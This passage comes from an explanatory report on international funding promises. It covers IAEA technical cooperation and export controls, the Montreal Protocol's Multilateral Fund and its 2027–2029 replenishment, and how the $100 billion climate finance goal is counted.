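The agency used most of its project budget in 2024, with an implementation rate of 86%. Multiplying this rate by the rate of attainment would not give a meaningful overall figure, because the implementation rate is a share of the project budget and the rate of attainment is a share of the target.

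### Clinics and crops instead of reactors

Much of the programme's assistance is training. In 2024 it supported 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits, and more than 3,700 people attended its courses. It also supplied scanners to hospitals in Benin and Senegal, mammography units to Latin America, and laboratory equipment for food and farming to 16 countries in Asia and the Pacific. Other projects use isotopes to trace groundwater, radiation to breed new crop varieties, and sterilised insects to suppress pests. In an earlier project in India, researchers working under an IAEA contract bred short-stemmed wheat that withstands bad weather.

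In 1968, when nuclear power looked like the energy of the future, many governments expected the treaty to bring them power reactors, and in some cases the technology to make their own fuel. The IAEA had already helped Mexico obtain a small research reactor and its fuel from the United States. But Goswami acknowledged that the agency had so far been able to assist nuclear power projects only "marginally", and hoped it would one day support them from planning to operation.

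Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) found that transfers had involved nuclear power technology in "relatively few cases" and were far more commonly small projects using isotopes and radiation. Fischer had helped negotiate the agency's Statute and then worked there for decades. In June 2025, power reactors were operating in only 31 countries.

Broken promises were not the only cause of this. According to Fischer, demand for new nuclear plants fell sharply in most Western countries in the early 1980s and almost to zero after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, so many rich countries had stopped building reactors for themselves. A large reactor also costs billions of dollars, which a fund of less than €100 million a year could never have paid for. The World Bank, an obvious lender, stayed out of nuclear power for decades. It signed a partnership agreement on nuclear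 energy with the IAEA only in June 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA strengthens financial partnerships*.

The IAEA has helped with nuclear power mainly by giving advice. Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and several other African countries have hosted IAEA teams that review whether a country has the laws, staff and infrastructure for a reactor. For many of the poorest members, which have small electricity grids and few cancer clinics, medical equipment may well be more useful than a reactor. But a government that joined the treaty hoping for a nuclear industry would not regard medical equipment as equivalent.

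### Export controls

Even well-funded projects cannot obtain some equipment, because the supplier's government won't license the export. The treaty requires IAEA safeguards on nuclear exports, and the main suppliers have added their own conditions. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting governments responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is not formally part of the treaty. Its guidelines, first published in 1978, call for restraint in exporting technology to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from spent fuel, both of which can serve power or weapons programmes.

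Suppliers defend these controls by citing Article IV of the treaty, which makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy subject to the articles that forbid the spread of weapons. They also argue that its phrase "fullest possible exchange" leaves room for limits. Many developing countries reply that the treaty already provides a check through IAEA inspections, and that a party that accepts them should be free to buy. The suppliers weakened their case in 2008, when they exempted India from their rule that a buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. India, which is outside the treaty, could then buy reactors and fuel on easier terms than the treaty allows its own non-nuclear members.

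It is hard to say how much the controls have hurt recipients. In June 2026, the G-77 and China complained of "delays and denials of equipment" and of visa restrictions on experts and trainees from developing countries, and said that both slow the programme. They named no country and gave no number of cases. The IAEA's payment record does not show the effect of the controls either, because a government can pay its full share into the fund and still refuse an export licence for a project the fund supports.

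### The promise of peaceful nuclear explosions

Article V of the treaty promises a further benefit, which nobody delivered. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. Such explosives could also serve as weapons, so countries that renounced nuclear weapons had to renounce them too. In return, Article V promised them, without discrimination, the benefits of any peaceful explosions. The charge for the devices was to be "as low as possible" and to exclude the cost of research and development.

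Peaceful nuclear explosions proved disappointing because they contaminated the ground and the natural gas, the public objected, and conventional methods were usually cheaper. The United States ended its programme in 1977, and the Soviet Union continued its domestic explosions until 1988. Neither conducted an explosion for another country under Article V. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would prohibit both peaceful and military nuclear explosions.

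Nothing was therefore delivered, but governments rarely call this a broken promise, because the benefit had lost its value before anyone could claim it. Article V was more precise than Article IV, with rules on price and against discrimination. Those rules could have protected a buyer from an expensive or selective supplier, but they did not help once the product turned out to be undesirable.

### Recipients' complaints and donors' replies

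IAEA members still argue about technical cooperation at the agency's meetings every year. Recipients mainly want funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable", and the G-77 and China say it has been none of these. They argue that money and staff have not kept pace with the number of countries receiving help, and they contrast the Technical Cooperation Fund with the money available for the agency's other work. The fund's 2025 target was less than a quarter of the operational regular budget, which the IAEA put at €435.8 million.

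The complaint about predictability is well founded for extrabudgetary money. These contributions more than tripled between 2019 and 2020, probably because donors paid for COVID-19 testing, and then almost halved in 2021. Payments to the fund itself changed by less than 10% in every year after 2016. The G-77 and China therefore insist that extrabudgetary money "should not and cannot replace" the fund. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article, adds that such money can give donor governments too much influence over the agency's priorities. It traces the agency's reliance on voluntary money to the 1980s, when large Western contributors began to oppose any real growth in the budgets of UN organisations.

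The evidence is mixed on whether the total is sufficient. The programme's resources from all sources grew by 72% between 2015 and 2024, well ahead of inflation. But about two-fifths of the increase was extrabudgetary money, the form of funding that recipients trust least.

The Iranian Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) goes further and blames the agency's "hyperfocus" on safeguards, the inspections that check for diversion to weapons. It says safeguards take most of the regular budget and leave technical cooperation dependent on extra donations. Safeguards are the largest item in that budget, but their share has recently been closer to two-fifths. Iran also paid nothing towards its €342,720 share of the fund in 2024, though banking sanctions complicate its payments abroad.

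Donors reply that the programme should use its existing money better. In the EU's *Agenda item 3* (2026), European governments report contributing more than €26 million for 2025 and ask the agency to set clearer priorities, avoid duplication, measure results with verifiable indicators and find new donors. In its own *Agenda item 3* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna asks that resources go primarily to the countries with the greatest development needs. This would help the poorest members, but if the total stays the same, it would leave less for middle-income countries that regard assistance as part of what the treaty promised them.

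Agreement has become harder to reach. Russia's mission in Vienna told RIA Novosti that in September 2026 the General Conference did not adopt any of its five customary resolutions on the agency's work, including the one on technical cooperation (*Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). These resolutions set priorities for the agency's staff, but the conference deals with the fund's yearly target separately.

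Recipients also object to conditions. The G-77 and China hold that any conditions on technical cooperation are inconsistent with the IAEA's Statute, and they don't want a country's nuclear security record to affect whether it gets a project. Their position protects members from political pressure, but it also rules out reserving the assistance for countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's ambassador, whose country has never joined the treaty, presented the bloc's objection to security conditions in June 2026.

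## How the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund raises and spends money

The Multilateral Fund supports only developing countries that have joined the Montreal Protocol, whereas the IAEA helps India even though India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The governments that designed the fund particularly wanted India and China to join the Protocol. In the late 1980s the two countries used few CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that the treaty first controlled, but both expected many millions of households to buy a first refrigerator. If they had stayed outside the treaty and built those refrigerators with CFCs, their emissions could have cancelled out much of the members' cuts.

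India and China wanted richer countries to pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals and to share the substitute technology. The United States resisted a new fund until June 1990, days before the parties met in London. The parties then agreed on $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and up to $80 million more if other developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so the budget rose to $240 million.

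A country's access to the fund's money still depends on its status under the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) include a request from the State of Palestine to be recognized as an Article 5 party, with the same eligibility for support as other Article 5 parties.

### Estimating the need

About a year before each three-year period begins, the parties agree on what the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel should study. For 2027–2029, they did this in Nairobi in November 2025. The panel reported in May 2026 and revised its figures after the parties questioned its experts in Bangkok in July. The parties settled the budget in Kigali in November.

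The panel first estimated the need at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The estimate combined money already committed to approved national plans with the expected cost of new plans, checks on consumption, energy efficiency work and running national ozone offices. Developing countries must now stop producing and consuming HCFCs, which replaced CFCs but still harm the ozone layer, by 1 January 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing existing equipment. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they must also cut HFCs in steps, because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not harm the ozone layer.

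Much of the argument in Bangkok concerned the starting point for the cuts. The treaty measures cuts from a reference level called the baseline. Suppose a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes a year and must come down to 90, but uses only 80 today. A calculation from the baseline allows for a cut of 10 tonnes, while one from actual use allows for none. The panel used baselines, as its terms of reference required. Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted it to use actual consumption, but several parties opposed this when the panel's new instructions were being drafted. Their case was reasonable, because demand for cooling is growing fast in hot countries, and a country that uses 80 tonnes now may need help to stay below 90.

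The panel also assumed that the 19 developing countries that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment would do so, which raised the estimate. It conceded to Japan that this was optimistic. It lowered the estimate by taking 15% off the cost of converting factories, to allow for foreign owners, whose share the fund does not pay. The estimate also left out some of the costs of training technicians, namely certification, licensing, safety standards and suitable equipment, and the panel had no method for costing digital monitoring tools.

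The parties finally asked the panel to use actual project costs from the previous six years. The revised range, $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, was about 4% lower at each end. The parties' later choice of a budget would change the figure far more than the months of dispute over method had.

### Dividing the bill

Almost fifty countries outside Article 5, the treaty's category for developing countries, pay into the fund. The parties set their shares by taking the UN's scale of assessments, removing the developing countries, and raising the remaining shares until they add up to 100%, capping any one country at 22%. In practice the cap affects only the United States. If the parties apply it to the $360 million of new money agreed for 2027–2029, the American share will be about $79 million, or $26 million a year.

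China is the second-largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, but it owes the Multilateral Fund nothing because it is an Article 5 party. It has also been the fund's largest recipient. Some donors would like richer developing countries to pay too, which Article 10 encourages. The EU cited that article during the July talks, though the Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the reference as a reminder about developed countries' contributions.

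A donor can pay in cash or deposit a promissory note, a treasury's written promise to pay on demand or on an agreed schedule, without interest. Promissory notes suit governments that can commit a sum now but prefer to release the cash over several years. The fund counts a note as payment when the donor deposits it, so a high payment rate does not always mean that the fund has received the cash. Donors may also provide up to a fifth of their contribution as direct projects with a developing country, if the fund's Executive Committee approves them.

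Since 2000, donors with low inflation have been able to choose a fixed exchange rate for the whole three-year period. For example, if a euro-area donor owes $9 million and the parties fix the rate at $1.20 to the euro, its contribution is set at €7.5 million. If the euro falls to $1.00 before the donor pays, the fund receives $7.5 million, which is $1.5 million less than budgeted, even though the donor has paid in full. If the euro rises, the fund gains. The option makes budgeting easier for finance ministries but moves the currency risk to the fund, so some shortfalls do not appear as arrears.

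### The Executive Committee

An Executive Committee of fourteen members, seven from developing countries and seven from donors, decides how to spend the money. The chair alternates between the two groups each year. The members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes and more than half of each group's votes, the same double majority the parties use for their own budget votes. With all fourteen voting, this means at least ten votes in favour, including at least four from each group, so four members of either group can block any project or rule.

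As of July 2026, the parties had never used this rule at their own meetings. That month they held an extraordinary meeting because they had failed the previous November to agree on the members of the committee that examines non-compliance. The head of the Ozone Secretariat hoped to avoid a vote, which would have been the first under the Protocol, and the parties approved the members by acclamation. The rule can still shape negotiations without being used, because each side knows that the other could defeat it in a vote.

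The World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Environment Programme and the UN Industrial Development Organization prepare projects with governments and carry them out. The fund's secretariat reviews the costs of each proposal, and often reduces them, before the committee considers it.

The committee's rules narrow what counts as an incremental cost. The fund does not pay to convert a factory built after a cut-off date, since a company could otherwise install the old technology and have donors pay to replace it. The cut-off date was 25 July 1995 for CFCs and is 1 January 2020 for HFCs in most developing countries. The fund also pays less when a factory exports much of its output to developed countries.

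The committee also capped grants. In 1995 it set the limit for household refrigerator factories at $13.76 per kilogram of annual CFC use eliminated. The invented refrigerator factory described earlier had an extra cost of $500,000 after savings. If it used 30 tonnes of CFCs a year, the cap would have been 30,000 × $13.76, or $412,800, and the owner would have had to pay the remaining $87,200. "All agreed incremental costs" can therefore be less than all the extra costs a company faces. The caps encouraged companies to choose cheaper conversions and allowed the committee to compare projects in very different industries.

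### Paying for China's CFC plants to close

In its early years the fund paid mainly for individual factories. But one factory could give up CFCs while a competitor expanded. From the late 1990s the committee moved towards agreements with governments. Under these agreements it pays in instalments, and a country must show that its total production or consumption has stayed below a yearly limit.

China's 1999 agreement on CFC production was one of the largest. A refrigerator factory can install a different compressor, but a plant that makes CFCs has to close or switch to another product. Most of its incremental cost is lost profit, along with the costs of dismantling equipment and compensating workers. After a technical audit of the plants, the committee and the Chinese government agreed on a total of $150 million.

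The fund was to pay $20 million at the start and $13 million in each of the following ten years. In return, China agreed to limit production to about 45,000 tonnes in 1999, 30,000 in 2003 and 13,500 in 2006, and to end it from 2010 except for exempted uses. The World Bank checked production at the plants each year, and the committee released the next instalment after considering the results. China had to cover any cost of closing the plants above $150 million and could keep any savings.

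The grant equals about $3.30 per kilogram of annual production under the first ceiling, all of which China gave up. This figure is not directly comparable with the cap for refrigerator factories, because closing a chemical plant is different work from converting an assembly line, and the fund paid separately for Chinese factories that used CFCs. China stopped producing CFCs, except for small amounts for asthma inhalers, in July 2007, about two and a half years early.

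Later agreements specify a penalty for each kilogram by which a country exceeds its limit. The committee can also postpone an instalment until the government supplies verified figures. These terms give donors some protection against waste after they have paid, and they give governments that meet their limits good reason to expect the next payment.

But verification at known factories cannot find undeclared ones, so it is useful to measure the air as well. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid to end both production and use. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Most of the earlier reduction lasted, and the episode does not mean that China had falsified its earlier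 closures.

### Contributions since 1991

The parties usually announce a replenishment as a single total, which combines new money from donors with carryover and sometimes expected interest.

| Period | Total budget ($m) | New contributions ($m) | Carryover and interest ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 1994–1996 | 510 | 455 | 55 |
| 1997–1999 | 540 | 466 | 74 |
| 2000–2002 | 475.7 | 440 | 35.7 |
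| 2003–2005 | 573 | 474 | 99 |
| 2006–2008 | 470 | 400.4 | 69.6 |
| 2009–2011 | 490 | 400 | 90 |
| 2012–2014 | 450 | 400 | 50 |
| 2015–2017 | 507.5 | 437.5 | 70 |
| 2018–2020 | 540 | 500 | 40 |
| 2021–2023 | 540 | 475 | 65 |
| 2024–2026 | 965 | – | – |
| 2027–2029 | 695 | 360 | 335 |

New contributions stayed between $400 million and $500 million in every period from 1994 to 2023, so inflation steadily reduced what they could buy.

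Donors paid about 90% of the contributions the parties asked of them for 1991–1993, slightly more for the next two periods, and 97% or more for most periods since 2000. These rates include payments that arrived years late, so a high rate is only weak evidence that the committee had the money when it needed it.

Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and other countries of the former Soviet bloc owed almost all of what remained unpaid from the first two periods. The treaty classified them as developed countries, and their shares were based on the UN's assessment scale, which was slow to reflect the collapse of their economies. Several needed foreign help to comply with the treaty. Their arrears are better evidence that their shares were set too high than that they acted in bad faith. The Western donors and Japan paid much closer to 100% of their shares in those periods.

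A smaller part of the gap consists of disputed contributions, where a donor does not accept that it owes the sum the parties assigned to it. The fund lists these amounts separately in its accounts and excludes them when it calculates the share paid. This makes little difference for most periods, but donors disputed about $32 million for 2006–2008, and counting that money as due would lower the share paid from about 98% to about 90%. The exclusion also affects comparisons with the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, because the IAEA divides payments by the whole target.

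The United States was still actively participating in the fund's negotiations in July 2026, when its delegates questioned the panel's methods and pressed for a lower estimate. This is evidence of its position on the next budget, but not of whether it had paid its contributions for 2025 and 2026. The ceiling on donors' shares limits how much the fund depends on the United States. If the United States paid nothing towards the 2027–2029 replenishment and every other donor paid in full, the new money would fall by 22%, from $360 million to about $281 million. The equivalent loss for the IAEA's fund in 2024 would have been slightly larger.

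### What the payments bought

The head of the Ozone Secretariat told the parties in Kigali in November 2026 that governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. The fund is responsible for only part of this, because developed countries, which were the main users when the treaty began, paid for their own conversions. The fund helped developing countries follow on a later timetable, in many cases while their industries were still growing.

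By December 2025 developing countries as a group were also consuming less HCFC than their limits allowed. In a briefing for the Executive Committee, the campaign group EIA (2025) put the latest consumption of 147 Article 5 countries at 12,857 tonnes, weighted by each chemical's damage to the ozone layer. But it was concerned that reported production had exceeded reported consumption every year since 2014. Stocks and reporting differences could explain some of the gap, but so could unreported use.

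Almost all parties have met their initial HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and the decline in developing countries had begun by 2023. The fund approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country. A UN Environment Programme official, quoted by allAfrica, said these investments had helped avoid emissions equivalent to more than 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

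Noncompliance has rarely been bad enough for the parties to impose a serious penalty. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first such suspension for those chemicals. Its case was unusual because international sanctions had interrupted the assistance it needed to comply. Most countries that miss a limit agree with the other parties on a plan to return to compliance, and many can draw on the fund while they carry it out.

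The fund's least certain results concern HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. Scientists measure more of it in the atmosphere than countries' reported emissions can explain. In Kigali the parties encouraged governments to share observational data voluntarily and asked their scientific panel for more analysis. EcoPortal reports that they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, partly because possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data. Until there are more stations, some of the fund's results will depend on figures that nobody can fully check.

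### The replenishment for 2027–2029

In 2023, the parties agreed to replenish the fund with $965 million for 2024–2026, up from $540 million for the previous three years. IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* describes this as the largest replenishment ever, with much of the money meant to address greenhouse gases.

Three years later, the parties cut the budget, agreeing on 7 November 2026 to $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, the smallest amount in any period since 1991–1993, before adjusting for inflation. The other $335 million, or 48% of the budget, is carryover. In the periods from 1994 to 2023, carryover and interest together never made up more than about 18%.

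The headline total fell by 28%. The amount donors have to contribute, now $360 million, probably fell much more, but how much depends on what share of the earlier $965 million budget was carryover. If none of it was, contributions fell by 63%. If a tenth was, they fell by 59%, and if a quarter was, they fell by half.

The budget is $535 million below the low end of the panel's estimate and $997 million below the high end. New contributions alone would cover 21% to 29% of the estimated need.

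#### Why donors wanted a smaller budget

Australia and the United States, both donors, argued in July that the funding agreed for 2024–2026 had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that any overestimate produced a large rollover of unspent money. American delegates accused the panel of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". Unspent money is also a practical concern for donors, because their finance ministries could have used it elsewhere and a large balance makes the next contribution harder to defend at home.

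The figures partly support their argument. If the whole $335 million came out of the $965 million budget, the fund needed only about $630 million for 2024–2026, and a budget of $695 million is 10% more than that. On this view, the parties have kept activity at roughly its recent level and stopped asking for money the fund could not use. After the meeting, the Ozone Secretariat similarly described the package as "continued and adequate support" that also dealt with the efficient use of unspent funds.

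Early compliance results also support the donors' position. If countries are ahead of their HCFC limits and have met their first HFC targets while the fund had money to spare, the earlier estimates of need were probably too high, at least for those years.

#### Why recipients wanted a larger one

Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon argued that their technical and financial needs were increasing, and asked for a replenishment in line with the panel's estimate. Rwanda's environment minister, whose government hosted the November meeting, called for "adequate and predictable" funding because everything else depended on it. After the decision, many delegates said that the sum did not match the growing needs of the next three years, according to EcoPortal.

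Spending in 2024–2026 is a weak guide to the cost of 2027–2029, partly because the treaty's HFC limits tighten. For most developing countries, the first HFC target was a freeze in 2024, at a level calculated partly from past use of HCFCs, which gave many of them room to increase their HFC use. The next is a 10% cut by 2029. A second group, which includes India and several Gulf states, faces its own freeze in 2028. The last HCFCs are also likely to be the hardest to remove, because they are spread among small workshops and repair businesses instead of large factories.

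Cuba argued that even a country that uses very little refrigerant needs a licensing system, trained customs officers and courses for technicians, and that funding for the first stage of HFC plans was already insufficient. The fund has traditionally linked grants to the quantity of chemicals a country gives up, so these fixed costs burden the smallest users most. Grenada, Bahrain and Lesotho supported Cuba's request that the Executive Committee take these costs into account when it next reviews its rules. The EU, Canada and the United States objected to the procedure, and the parties closed the item without a decision.

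Money can also go unspent for reasons other than low need. Projects take time to prepare, national plans must be reviewed, and the committee may be slow to adopt the rules that new kinds of work require. The fund was still considering a programme for managing refrigerants from the factory to disposal, which the committee did not plan to discuss until June 2027. In December 2025, EIA had urged the committee to use the large remaining balance and called the underspending "missed opportunities". Donors would not achieve more simply by increasing a budget that the fund does not spend, but the unspent balance does not prove that there was nothing useful to pay for.

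#### How much of the budget is certain

Carryover is as useful to a recipient as new money, provided the fund has actually received it. The Ozone Secretariat's draft decision, prepared before the meeting with the amounts left blank, described part of the new budget as coming from "anticipated contributions due" and other sources for 2024–2026. Carryover can therefore include money that donors still owe. If $50 million of those contributions never arrived, the fund would have $645 million to spend, even if every donor paid its full share for 2027–2029.

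The budgets for 2024–2026 and 2027–2029 also both include the $335 million carried over between them. Counting that sum once, the two budgets total about $1.325 billion over six years, or $221 million a year. That is still more than the $180 million a year under the earlier three-year budgets of $540 million, though part of the increase only makes up for inflation.

The donors' case is stronger for the past than for the future. The balance shows that the fund did not, and perhaps could not, use all of its record budget, but not that developing countries can remove the remaining HCFCs and begin cutting HFCs for about half of what the panel expects. The panel's figure may well be too high, given its assumption about ratification. But $695 million would be enough only if even the panel's low estimate were at least 77% above the true cost, and the revision based on six years of actual project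 costs had lowered that estimate by only 4%.

The parties can use the next replenishment to correct part of any mistake. According to allAfrica, the panel expects a need of between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion in 2030–2032 and between $600 million and $700 million in 2033–2035, and it told Bahrain in July that some costs could be moved between the three periods. Some HFC work can be postponed because the deepest cuts are due in the 2040s. There is much less scope to delay HCFC projects, because the deadline for ending production and consumption is the day after the 2027–2029 period ends.

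## The $100 billion climate finance goal

Developed countries jointly promised $100 billion a year in climate finance, so no government owes a set share, whereas each donor to the Multilateral Fund does. They also set the goal without agreeing on what would count towards it. The money comes from aid ministries, development banks, climate funds, export credit agencies and private investors and does not pass through a single fund, so someone has to collect and add up the figures to determine whether donors kept the promise.

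### How money enters the total

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has done this since 2015 at the donors' request. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* divides the total into four components.

| Component | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Bilateral public finance | Grants, loans and equity investments from donor governments' agencies and banks |
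| Multilateral public finance | Grants, loans and equity investments from development banks and climate funds, reduced to developed countries' share |
| Export credits | Loans, guarantees and insurance from official agencies that help a country's exporters, mostly for renewable energy |
| Mobilised private finance | Private investment credited to public grants, loans, equity or guarantees |

A loan enters the total at face value, so lending $100 million adds as much as giving it away.

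A guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower defaults. Suppose an aid agency guarantees a private bank's $50 million loan to a wind farm. The agency pays nothing at first, so nothing enters the public columns, but the $50 million counts as mobilised private finance. A guarantee from an export credit agency enters the total as an export credit instead.

The OECD counts toward the total only the share of development bank finance that it attributes to developed countries, because developing countries are shareholders too. For the World Bank's main arm, that share is 71.3%. If this arm lends $100 million for a solar park and is credited with attracting $40 million from private investors, the total includes $71.3 million as public finance and $28.5 million as private finance. In 2024 this adjustment excluded $20.8 billion of the development banks' own climate finance.

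When several public bodies support one project, the rules let each claim only part of the private money, which prevents double counting. They also exclude private investment that follows a change in government policy. But they assign credit based on each public body's role in the deal, which cannot show whether the investors would have invested anyway.

The total also reflects promises more than spending. *A fair share of climate finance?* (Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues, 2025), a study from the think tank ODI Global, adapts the OECD's method and describes the result as commitments rather than disbursements.

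The figures also appear late. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, governments' data can take three to four years to come out, so the OECD asks donors for advance copies. For 2023 and 2024, it had to estimate one donor's bilateral finance from that donor's aid statistics. It did not name the donor, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total depends on the estimate. The OECD says data for 2025, the goal's final year, will not be available before 2027.

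### The record from 2013 to 2024

The figures in this table are in billions of dollars. Those up to 2022 come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026).

| Year | Bilateral public | Multilateral public | Export credits | Mobilised private | Total |
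|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 52.4 |
| 2014 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 1.6 | 16.7 | 61.8 |
| 2015 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 2.5 | – | – |
| 2016 | 28.0 | 18.9 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 58.5 |
| 2017 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 71.6 |
| 2018 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 79.9 |
| 2019 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 80.4 |
| 2020 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 89.6 |
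| 2022 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 132.8 |
| 2024 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 4.6 | 30.5 | 136.7 |

The OECD changed how it measured private finance in 2015, so it has no total for that year, and the two earlier totals are not comparable with the later ones.

Developed countries reached 83% of the goal in 2020 and 90% in 2021. They first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late, when the total rose by $26.3 billion. Development banks supplied almost half of that increase.

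The annual totals for 2020 to 2024 add up to $558 billion, $58 billion more than five years at $100 billion. Donors can fairly point to this surplus, but the goal was annual and had no provision for averaging. It was also not indexed to inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 46% between 2009, when donors made the promise, and 2024, so the record 2024 total was worth about $93 billion in 2009 prices.

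Half of the growth in climate finance since 2016 came from multilateral institutions, a quarter from private investors and only a fifth from donors' bilateral programmes. Development banks borrow on financial markets against their shareholders' capital and lend out what they borrow. Donors can therefore raise the total through the banks without asking their parliaments for an equal sum.

### What the 2024 total consisted of

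| Part | Amount ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public finance | 101.6 | 74% of the total |
| Mobilised private finance | 30.5 | 22% of the total |
| Export credits | 4.6 | 3% of the total |
| Loans | 68.5 | 67% of public finance |
| Grants | 29.7 | 29% of public finance |
| Adaptation | 34.7 | 25% of the total |
| Low-income countries | 9.6 | 7% of the total |

Public finance fell by 2.6% in 2024 while mobilised private finance grew by 33%. Without the private increase, the total would have dropped to about $129 billion. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) suggests that aid cuts may have begun to affect public finance. It calls the fall the first ever, although the OECD's series also shows a small one in 2015. Jachnik, who led the OECD's work, gave AFP the milder explanation that bilateral finance had risen unusually fast in 2023 and then partly returned to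 its earlier trend (eNCA, *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*). Bilateral finance was still higher in 2024 than in 2022, which is consistent with his explanation.

The shift towards private money matters most to the poorest countries, because they attract little of it. Low-income countries received 3% of mobilised private finance between 2016 and 2024, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Their climate finance from all sources peaked at $11.1 billion in 2022, fell to $8.4 billion the next year and recovered only partly in 2024.

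Loans are less of a problem for low-income countries. They received about 65% of their public climate finance as grants over the same period, so middle-income countries borrowed most heavily. But loans made up more than half of climate finance for the least developed countries, a broader UN category that includes some middle-income ones, according to Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*. Eurodad is a network of European groups that campaign on debt.

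Adaptation means preparing for the effects of a changed climate, for example with flood defences or hardier crops. It depends on grants more than mitigation does, because a flood barrier earns no revenue to repay a loan. In 2021 governments called on developed countries to at least double their adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025. To meet that target, donors would have had to increase adaptation finance by another $5.8 billion, or 18%, in 2025.

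### What a $100 million loan is worth

The grant element of a loan is the part that the lender in effect gives away:

grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments / face value)

A lower-middle-income country might borrow $100 million at 2% interest and repay $5 million of the principal every year for 20 years, plus interest on the outstanding balance. It would pay $7 million in the first year, $5.1 million in the last and $121 million in total. The present value of those payments depends on the rate used to discount them.

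| Way of valuing the loan | Discount rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Face value, as in the $100 billion total | None | $100 million |
| Saving to a borrower that would otherwise pay 10% | 10% | $46 million |
| Grant equivalent at the rate in the OECD's aid statistics | 7% | $34 million |
| Cost to a donor that borrows at 3%, with 1% added for the risk of default | 4% | $16 million |

The loan costs the donor $16 million and is worth $46 million to the borrower, which could not have borrowed so cheaply elsewhere. A government that wants credit for its generosity should cite the $16 million, while a finance minister deciding whether to accept the loan would look at the $46 million.

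The differences are just as large for real loans. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), a method note for the charity Oxfam, estimates the grant elements of climate loans from each lender. For Japan's concessional loans in 2024, meaning those on easier terms than the market offers, it puts the average at 69.7% with the OECD's discount rates and 41.9% with rates based on what Japan pays to borrow. A typical $100 million loan of this kind therefore added $100 million to the total but cost Japan about $42 million. For the World Bank's main lending arm the estimate was −4.6%, so the bank could expect a small profit even after allowing for defaults.

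### Oxfam's estimate and the OECD's defence

Applying this approach to the total, Kowalzig and colleagues estimate donors' real financial effort at $31 billion to $42.5 billion in 2023 and $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion in 2024. Oxfam's earlier estimate for 2022 was $28 billion to $35 billion. The method has changed somewhat since then, so the increase is not a precise measure of growth.

Oxfam replaces the face value of loans with their grant equivalent, excludes private finance, export credits, equity and guarantees, and discounts projects that are only partly related to climate. Donors label climate as either the principal aim of a project or a significant one. When it is only a significant aim, some governments count as little as 30% of the cost and others as much as 100%. A $10 million rural road with better drainage could thus add $3 million or $10 million to the total, depending on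 which government paid for it. For most projects of this kind, Oxfam's lower estimate counts 30% of the cost and its upper estimate no more than 50%.

Loans account for most of the difference between the OECD's and Oxfam's figures for 2024, a gap of $92 billion to $104 billion. Subtracting Oxfam's figures from the OECD's suggests that roughly $60 billion of the gap comes from loans and other public money that donors expect to get back. Excluding private finance and export credits accounts for about $35 billion, and discounting grants for weak relevance to climate accounts for $7 billion at most.

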